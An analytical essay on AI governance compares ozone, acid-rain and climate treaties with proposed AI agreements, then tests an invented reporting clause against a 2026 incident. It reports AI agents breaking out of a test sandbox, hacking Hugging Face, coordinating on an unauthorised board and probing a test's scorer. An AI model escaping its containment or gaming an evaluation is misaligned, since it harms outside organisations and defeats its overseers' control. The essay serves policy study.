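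The UN Environment Programme estimated in November 2025 that the world would warm by 2.3 to 2.5°C this century if states kept all their pledges, and by 2.8°C under the policies then in force. Estimates at the time of the Paris Agreement were between 3 and 3.5°C. The agreement's goal is to hold warming well below 2°C. Part of the improvement came from cheaper solar panels and batteries rather than from the treaty.

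The biodiversity agreements followed a similar path. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* notes that the first two protocols to the Convention on Biological Diversity entered into force ten and twenty-one years after the convention did. The ozone agreements are the exception, so supporters of putting procedure first shouldn't treat them as typical.

### Why ozone went faster

In 1987, both sides could expect substitutes for CFCs at a tolerable price, though not all of them were on sale yet. DuPont, the American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had dropped its main research on replacements in the early 1980s, when regulation looked unlikely, and resumed it in 1986. The prospect of limits helped produce the substitutes that made the limits affordable. Fossil fuels had no comparable replacement in the 1990s. Power stations could remove sulphur with existing equipment, though it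 was expensive.

CFCs also came from a small number of chemical companies, some of which could profit from selling the replacements. Greenhouse gases come from nearly every farm, factory and vehicle, and an agreement has to cover all of them.

The damage was easy to see, too. Newspapers printed satellite images of the ozone hole beside warnings about skin cancer, and Germans could walk through a sick forest. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein compares the two treaties' costs and benefits for the United States. American officials estimated that the ozone cuts would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it more than $1 trillion in benefits, even if no other country joined. One economic model estimated that Kyoto would cost the United States $325 billion and bring it $12 billion in benefits. The sums are debatable, but they help explain why the same government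 pressed for one treaty and abandoned the other.

Monitoring made the most difference for acid rain, because it showed governments that their countries were victims as well as polluters. Climate research has revealed a lot of damage, but much of it falls on poor countries and later generations, so the research has done less to change the interests of the largest emitters.

Advanced AI has few producers, as ozone-depleting chemicals did. But in what countries would have to give up, limiting AI looks more like cutting greenhouse gas emissions, since no substitute offers the same military and commercial advantages as the most advanced systems. The superintelligence draft concedes that its cap would give up the American lead, and estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. An American president who believes this would see little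 benefit in acting alone, unlike the officials who worked on ozone.

Incident reports could change governments' interests, as the air monitoring did, if they showed governments that AI systems were harming their own institutions. The OpenAI agent's entry into an Australian health portal was an early case, which Australia's prime minister disclosed on the same day the UN Security Council was discussing AI risk. But American and Chinese consent matters most, so to have the same effect as the air monitoring, the reports would have to alarm those two governments about the systems their own companies build.

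### Did the treaties cause the cuts?

States complied with the sulphur and ozone protocols, but that alone doesn't show that the protocols succeeded. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argue that high compliance often means governments promised little. They define the depth of an agreement as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. A country already on course to cut its sulphur emissions by 35 percent can sign a treaty requiring 30 percent, comply fully and change nothing. States have more reason to cheat on deep agreements, so those agreements need stronger enforcement.

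In 2005, two other political scientists, Evan Ringquist and Tatiana Kostadinova, tested whether the 1985 sulphur protocol had reduced emissions, allowing for the fact that countries chose whether to join. Members cut their sulphur emissions substantially, but the study detected no effect from the protocol itself. Britain refused to sign, yet its emissions also fell by about a third between 1980 and 1993, as heavy industry declined and power companies began to burn less coal. The study tested only the protocol, so it doesn't settle whether the earlier convention's research and meetings had pushed governments towards the cuts before they signed.

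Kyoto's record is similar. Igor Shishlov and colleagues found in 2016 that all 36 countries that fully took part in its first period complied, nine of them only by using the treaty's trading schemes. But emissions in Eastern Europe had collapsed along with its industry after 1990, so several countries met their targets without climate policies.

This argument counts against both sides of the AI debate. States reporting on time under a procedural treaty would not show that they were ready for a cap, since reporting requires much less of them. But an early cap could be just as shallow, because governments might agree to one set above anything their companies planned to train and then announce full compliance. The European Community tried to set a similarly loose limit on CFC factories in 1985.

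No one can observe what would have happened if states had insisted on limits from the start. In all three cases, somebody proposed limits at the beginning and powerful governments refused. This suggests that the alternative to the procedural treaty was no treaty, though a smaller group might have agreed on cuts sooner, as the 30 percent club did in 1984. Starting with limits is also not always quicker. A 1954 treaty restricted where tankers could discharge oil at sea, but crews could break it unseen, and many did. The political scientist Ronald Mitchell found that tanker owners complied much better with rules from the 1970s, which required equipment that inspectors could check in port.

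### How long is 30 months in AI?

The red-lines appeal assumes that AI development will outpace diplomacy. One way to test this is to compare the gaps in the table with how fast AI systems are improving at long tasks. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic put the doubling time of METR's time horizon at roughly four months. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) gave 4.2 months for a stricter version, the length of task that systems complete 80 percent of the time.

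If the length of the tasks AI can complete doubled every four months, it would double 7.5 times in the 30 months between the ozone convention and its protocol, growing by a factor of about 180. METR's usual scoring rule gave GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours, so a system with a time horizon 180 times as long could complete a task that takes a skilled person about a year of work. Over the 68 months of the air pollution case, the factor would be 2^17, or about 131,000.

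These figures are arithmetic rather than a forecast, and they depend heavily on the doubling time. METR's longer record, from 2019 to 2025, gives about seven months, which would reduce the factor for 30 months from 180 to about 20. Its estimate for the period since 2024, in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), was 89 days, which would raise the factor to about 1,200. The starting point is also uncertain, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks and did not think the Sol figure robust.

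The trend could also stop if developers run short of chips, electricity, money or suitable training data, or it could speed up further if AI systems do research. Extending the four-month doubling time over the 153 months Kyoto took to enter into force would give a system able to do tasks nearly two billion working years long, a number with no practical meaning. A longer time horizon on software tasks is also not the same as greater danger, since a system might become dangerous after two more doublings or remain controllable after ten.

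The calculation does show that the technology states regulate in a second treaty may not resemble the one they studied under the first. CFCs were the same molecules in 1987 as in 1985, but after AI negotiators had collected incident reports for two years, most of the reports would describe systems that companies had already replaced.

The treaty gaps also depend on where one starts counting. Chemists warned about CFCs in 1974, and Sweden raised acid rain at a UN conference in 1972. Measured from those warnings, limits took about thirteen years in both cases. Frightened governments can move much faster. After the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow agreed on a hotline in June 1963 and signed a ban on most kinds of nuclear test less than seven weeks later. The crisis helped bring about both agreements, but the hotline didn't produce the ban, which the two sides had been discussing since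 1958.

### Would governments accept limits now?

Supporters of putting procedure first reply that states would not agree to an early cap. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* argues similarly that almost any agreement may be better than none if most of the field would otherwise go unregulated. Even a vague convention gives states a meeting where they can ask for stronger commitments.

American statements in autumn 2026 support this reply. On 23 September, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control", according to Yeni Şafak's *US 'totally rejects' globalist controls on superintelligence at UN*. He saw no reason to pause development or to restrict it through new global bodies. He accepted international dialogue provided that it did not lead to global governance, according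 to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. Procedural duties between governments might fit that position, but a treaty cap with international inspectors plainly would not.

China's position is harder to read. At the same meeting its ambassador, Fu Cong, called for a global system of governance by consensus as soon as possible. CNews, relaying a report by Politico, attributed three measures to him: technical standards, better laws and emergency responses. None of these is a cap or a ban, though CNews described his proposal as a call for restrictions. A government that trails its rival can also favour global rules because they would slow the leader. Fu said that some major powers wanted to keep their superiority through monopoly.

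Other governments are paying more attention to AI. In September 2026, 128 of the 194 statements in the UN General Assembly's general debate mentioned it, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The Security Council's meeting was its first on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems. Positions can also change quickly, as West Germany's did in 1982. By late November, Trump was talking about "joint guardrails" with China, though neither government had published limits.

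Supporters of early limits know that political will is lacking, and the superintelligence draft acknowledges this and includes a staged path to the full agreement. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) propose that states first build an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI work on demand. States could do this without first agreeing that a halt is necessary. It would take more than a reporting treaty, because governments would need to be able to monitor chips and enforce restrictions at short notice. But states would make the slow preparations before the political decision, so a scare could lead to a halt within weeks rather than to the start of negotiations.

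A calculation with invented numbers shows where the two sides differ. Suppose insisting on limits now has a 10 percent chance of producing them immediately and otherwise produces nothing. Suppose starting with procedure has a 50 percent chance of eventually leading to limits, but they help only if they arrive before the dangerous step. The table gives the chance that limits arrive in time, for a low and a high yearly probability of that step.

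| Gap between the first treaty and limits | Dangerous step has a 10% chance each year | Dangerous step has a 50% chance each year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 years, as with ozone | 38% | 9% |
| 5.7 years, as with air pollution | 28% | 1% |
| 12.8 years, as with Kyoto's entry into force | 13% | Less than 0.1% |

Starting with procedure does better than the 10 percent chance in every row with the lower danger and worse in every row with the higher danger, though only slightly worse if limits follow as fast as they did for ozone. The example leaves out any protection from the reports in the meantime, assumes that no procedural treaty would follow a failed attempt at limits, and uses the same 50 percent chance for every gap. Someone who expects the dangerous step within a year or two can therefore reasonably press for limits, even though the attempt will probably fail, while someone who expects it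 in ten years can reasonably accept the procedural treaty that governments will sign.

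## How could a procedural AI agreement be written so that it can lead to limits?

A treaty that contains only duties to report and assess leaves governments free to go no further. Negotiators can make it harder to stop there by writing a route to limits into the original treaty, so that later limits need little or no new agreement. They can do this in five ways: a deadline for the first protocol, a trigger that brings in a limit automatically, a provisional limit that stands unless governments vote it down, a rule that puts the burden of proving safety on the developer, and a limit that expires unless governments renew it.

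### How the devices work and fail

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews Villalobos and Maas's advice that a framework convention on AI should list its future protocols and set a timetable for negotiating them. Missing a deadline embarrasses governments, but the timetable obliges them only to negotiate, and they can meet it with a protocol that requires almost nothing. Drafters could add a fallback, such as a compute cap that takes effect if no protocol exists by the deadline. A government that dislikes the fallback would then have a reason to bargain, but also a reason to refuse to ratify the treaty or to withdraw shortly before the deadline.

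With an automatic trigger, governments agree in advance that a certain finding brings in a certain limit. They bargain before they know whose system the limit will affect, and no one has to ratify it afterwards. The weakness of this approach is that the finding may not show that a system is dangerous. Scholefield and colleagues cite Luca Righetti's argument that a system which passes a test for a dangerous ability is not necessarily dangerous, although one that fails is probably safe in that respect. For example, a model that answers questions about biology may still be little help to a novice who wants to build a weapon. Righetti would first identify a result that would persuade policymakers to halt development, such as one from a randomised trial with novices, and then design the test around it. Such a trial takes time, so the developer may release the system before it ends.

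Governments could instead let an expert council decide when the danger is great enough to require limits. Finke discusses such councils for deciding when to relax a cap, but his objections apply here too. A government may weigh unemployment against loss of control differently from the council, or may be less cautious. Governments would see the council as a limit on their sovereignty and be less willing to join. He suggests asking the experts narrower questions, which leaves less to dispute, but the experts may then miss a danger nobody thought to ask about.

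A provisional limit takes effect before the parties vote on it. If a treaty has 30 parties and two thirds must object to remove the limit, 20 governments have to act, so the limit stays in place if 11 do nothing. This helps when most governments are undecided. It also lets a minority keep a mistaken limit in place, and a powerful state may refuse to join a treaty under which it could not protect its own companies.

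Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who have drafted a treaty, would require developers to prove that their systems are safe, as many high-risk industries must. If the risks were unknown, the developer could not go ahead. The developer might submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risks stay below a maximum set by the regulator. American nuclear regulators, for example, aim to keep the chance of damage to a reactor's core below one in 10,000 a year. AI developers can't yet calculate risk so exactly, and Miotti and Wasil concede that developers cannot explain how their systems reach conclusions. A strict assessor would therefore refuse every system, which amounts to a ban, while a lenient one would approve any well-written argument.

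An expiry date makes each of these limits easier to accept, but as Finke points out, companies then know exactly when to lobby. Governments may also have to restrict developers' preparations for the day the limit ends, which would make the agreement harder to enforce.

### A draft that fixes the limits first

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* puts the limits in its text and uses expert findings mainly to adjust them. Besides the general cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, it sets a cap of 10²³ FLOP on further training of models that existed before the treaty. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone can download many of them. Those models can't be taken away from people, so the lower cap is meant to prevent large improvements to them.

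The draft also restricts four kinds of research: better training methods for general-purpose systems, training methods that evade monitoring by spreading work across many sites, advances in making AI chips, and designs for more powerful or efficient chips. A division of the treaty's technical body sorts this research into a controlled class, which governments must monitor, and a prohibited class, which nobody may carry out, fund, teach or publish. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, is not restricted. The drafters call restricting research "normally a bad idea", but they fear sudden jumps in AI capability. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress.

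The technical body can change the caps and the boundaries of the research ban, but the United States and China, the initial members of the Executive Council, can each veto a change. If delay would be a security risk, the body's director-general can make a change immediately, but it lapses after 30 days unless both governments approve it. Amendments to the main text also need only the Council's consensus, so other parties can recommend amendments but not vote on them.

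A veto protects whatever the treaty already contains. In this draft, the veto stops either government from raising the cap alone. If the treaty contained only reporting duties, the same veto would let either government block the first cap.

An appendix sketches a path in six stages, which the drafters describe as a hypothetical scenario and not a recommendation. The first four lead up to the treaty:

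1. Washington and Beijing issue a joint declaration that includes a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They begin tracking chips and studying verification.
2. They open secure channels between officials, exchange confidential yearly accounts of their most consequential systems, and give advance notice of major training runs.
3. They negotiate the caps and research restrictions, and test ways to verify how chips are used.
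4. The treaty takes effect.

In the last two stages, the world works on the problems that make superintelligence dangerous and then builds it safely. The early stages resemble a procedure-first approach, except for the substantive promise about cyberattacks. But no deadline or trigger moves governments from one stage to the next, so they could stay in the second indefinitely. The incident channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026 belongs to the second stage, and its published terms don't commit either side to negotiating limits.

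Finke observes that early proposals to limit AI, including this one, focused on the restrictions and included little about how they would end. The draft does list possible conditions for ending them, such as a consensus that methods for controlling a superintelligence's goals work, but it leaves the details open. It also places heavy burdens on states that leave. A state must give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters, and other states may later sabotage or bomb its facilities if they have credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence. Finke, who proposes four months' notice, warns that governments are more likely to violate an agreement that leaves them too little sovereignty.

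The drafters concede that governments could abuse the tracking of chips and researchers. They consider an unrestricted race more dangerous, because it could leave a handful of people in control of superintelligence.

### A treaty that pauses only what fails

Scholefield and colleagues propose a "conditional" treaty, in which a pause depends on a judgement about a particular system. Its compute threshold selects systems for close examination but does not itself prohibit any. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would set and revise the threshold. Scholefield and colleagues give no figure, but in the proposals they review, regulation would begin at thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP.

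The institutes or other public bodies would test each model above the threshold at intervals during development, with access to some or all of its inner workings. Accredited private auditors could examine the developer's security and risk management. If the institutes decided that a model posed an unacceptable risk, whether from misuse, malfunction or loss of control, the states would have to ensure that its development paused. Ideally, the treaty would cover military systems too.

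The proposal does not settle who bears the burden of proof. The institutes "should be convinced" that a model poses no unacceptable risk, which puts the burden on the developer, but a pause follows only if they determine that the model does pose such a risk. A developer might therefore keep training while the institutes were unsure whether the risk was acceptable. This could be the usual situation, since the UK's institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe.

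Another weakness is that each country controls its own institute. The deepest tests require secret information, so an institute may be able to run them only on models from its own country, and the other institutes would have to accept its results. American officials would then decide whether American companies had to pause. The proposal has no voting rule for disagreements between institutes.

The superintelligence draft argues directly against waiting to pause, because once a dangerous system exists, governments must control how people use it as well as what they train. Other researchers doubt that any AI treaty is feasible soon, because the major powers are rivals and ratification is slow. They would prefer to strengthen existing bodies and non-binding agreements. Scholefield and colleagues accept that governments may act only after concrete harm, so they consider incident reporting crucial.

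### An invented clause, applied to the Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 can be used to test whether an incident report could lead to a limit. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing the hacking abilities of several models with reduced safeguards. The models got round the controls isolating them from the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Most of the activity came from a research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI used only internally. METR's investigation found that the roughly 700 attacking agents belonged to a group of about 1,200 that exchanged messages on an unauthorised board.

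Suppose a treaty between the United States, China and 28 other countries had contained this clause:

*Each Party shall notify the others within 72 hours after a developer on its territory discovers that its AI system has entered another organisation's computers without permission. Independent experts shall assess the incident within 30 days of the notice. If they find a risk of serious harm from similar systems, the limit they recommend shall bind all Parties for 180 days, unless two thirds of the Parties object.*

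The table assumes that each step happens on the last permitted day.

| Date | What happened | Position under the clause |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July 2026 | The agents attacked Hugging Face | The clock had not started |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | Still no duty to notify, because no developer had identified its own system |
| 20 July | OpenAI traced the attack to its agents | The 72 hours began |
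| 21 July | OpenAI published a statement | The United States could already have sent its notice |
| 23 July | No major disclosure | Notice due, and the 30 days began |
| 5 August | OpenAI presented a timeline at Black Hat, a security conference | The experts could have learned how the agents coordinated |
| 22 August | The detailed reports were still unpublished | Assessment due, and the limit began |
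| 26 August | OpenAI published its report, as did METR with Redwood Research, a safety research group | The limit was four days old |
| 18 February 2027 | Not yet known | The limit expires |

The clock started late because OpenAI did not learn until late that it was responsible. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that, after an internal investigation, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and discovered its responsibility when it learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. The clock might have started a few days earlier under a clause that counted from when a developer first had reason to suspect its system.

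Because OpenAI is on its territory, the United States would have had to send the notice, but the government would have depended on the company for the facts. If the company and the government each had 72 hours, the notice would have been due on 26 July and the assessment on 25 August, still a day before the detailed reports. Hugging Face is also an American company, so a clause limited to harm abroad might not have applied.

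### What the experts could have known

Experts who relied on published material would have seen only part of the problem by 22 August. After Hugging Face released its technical account, Fortune (2026) reported on 29 July that the agents had been looking for answers to help them pass a hacking test called ExploitGym. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, found no published results from the technical report or the outside assessment as of 16 August. By then OpenAI had updated its description of the incident to include limited use of four accounts on other services.

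The reports of 26 August described a failure that had gone on for longer. The behaviour had emerged in OpenAI's research environment in May, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, and the company judged it a failure of alignment as much as of security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that OpenAI had missed several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of test environments. METR also revised the likely motive, finding that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

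An assessment based on the earlier picture might have recommended only better isolation for one kind of test. Treaty experts with access to OpenAI's logs could have learned of the deeper problem sooner, if their access had gone back to May. OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

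The experts would also have had to choose a limit that fitted the danger. Forbidding companies to test hacking abilities with reduced safeguards on any infrastructure that could reach the internet would be more suitable than banning public release or capping new training. A release ban would not have affected a system that OpenAI used internally, and a training cap would not have stopped a finished model from running.

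### Where a state could block the limit

With 30 parties, the United States would have needed 19 others to join it in voting the limit down. It could more easily have blocked the limit earlier, by arguing that an accident during a test was not an incident under the treaty, or by withholding OpenAI's logs so that the experts could reach no finding. Drafters could guard against withheld logs by making a standard limit apply whenever a state refuses access. Even then, the United States could decline to enforce the limit or leave the treaty. To enforce the limit, it would need a domestic law that allowed it to stop a company's internal tests.

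The clause also gives governments less reason to report honestly. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a government lost 10 if it reported an event and 15 if it was caught hiding it, so reporting was the better choice only if the chance of discovery was above 67 percent. If a report also brought a limit that made the government lose another 20, those losses would rise to 30 and 35, and the chance would have to exceed 30 ÷ 35, or about 86 percent.

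Binding all parties equally removes part of this burden, the fear of falling behind. Finke puts the American lead over China at around seven months, so a limit that halted only American development for 180 days would use up most of it. But under an equal limit, a country that is behind could be tempted to report a minor accident of its own in the hope of slowing the leader.

### Compared with reporting alone and with a cap

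A duty only to report would have required a notice by 23 July, two days after OpenAI (2026) published its first statement. Unless the notice contained unpublished details, other governments would have learned almost nothing from it, and no limit would have followed. The invented clause would have added a limit 40 days after the attack ended, too late to help Hugging Face but possibly in time to prevent a similar attack by another company's agents.

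A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, in force before OpenAI trained its research model, would probably have prevented the attack. Even DeepSeek-R1 exceeded that cap, so a model on the scale of GPT-5.6 Sol would almost certainly have been illegal. The cap would also have ruled out many systems that have never carried out an attack. If it had taken effect after the training, it would have helped much less, because the superintelligence draft allows people to keep running existing models.

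The invented clause could have led to a limit before the attack only if it had an earlier trigger. A limit can take up to 33 days from discovery, so OpenAI would have had to discover a reportable event by 7 June for a limit to begin before 11 July. The behaviour had already emerged by then, and a duty to report escapes from test environments might have covered it. But OpenAI missed the warning signs, so the duty would have worked only if someone had monitored the agents closely enough to recognise an escape.
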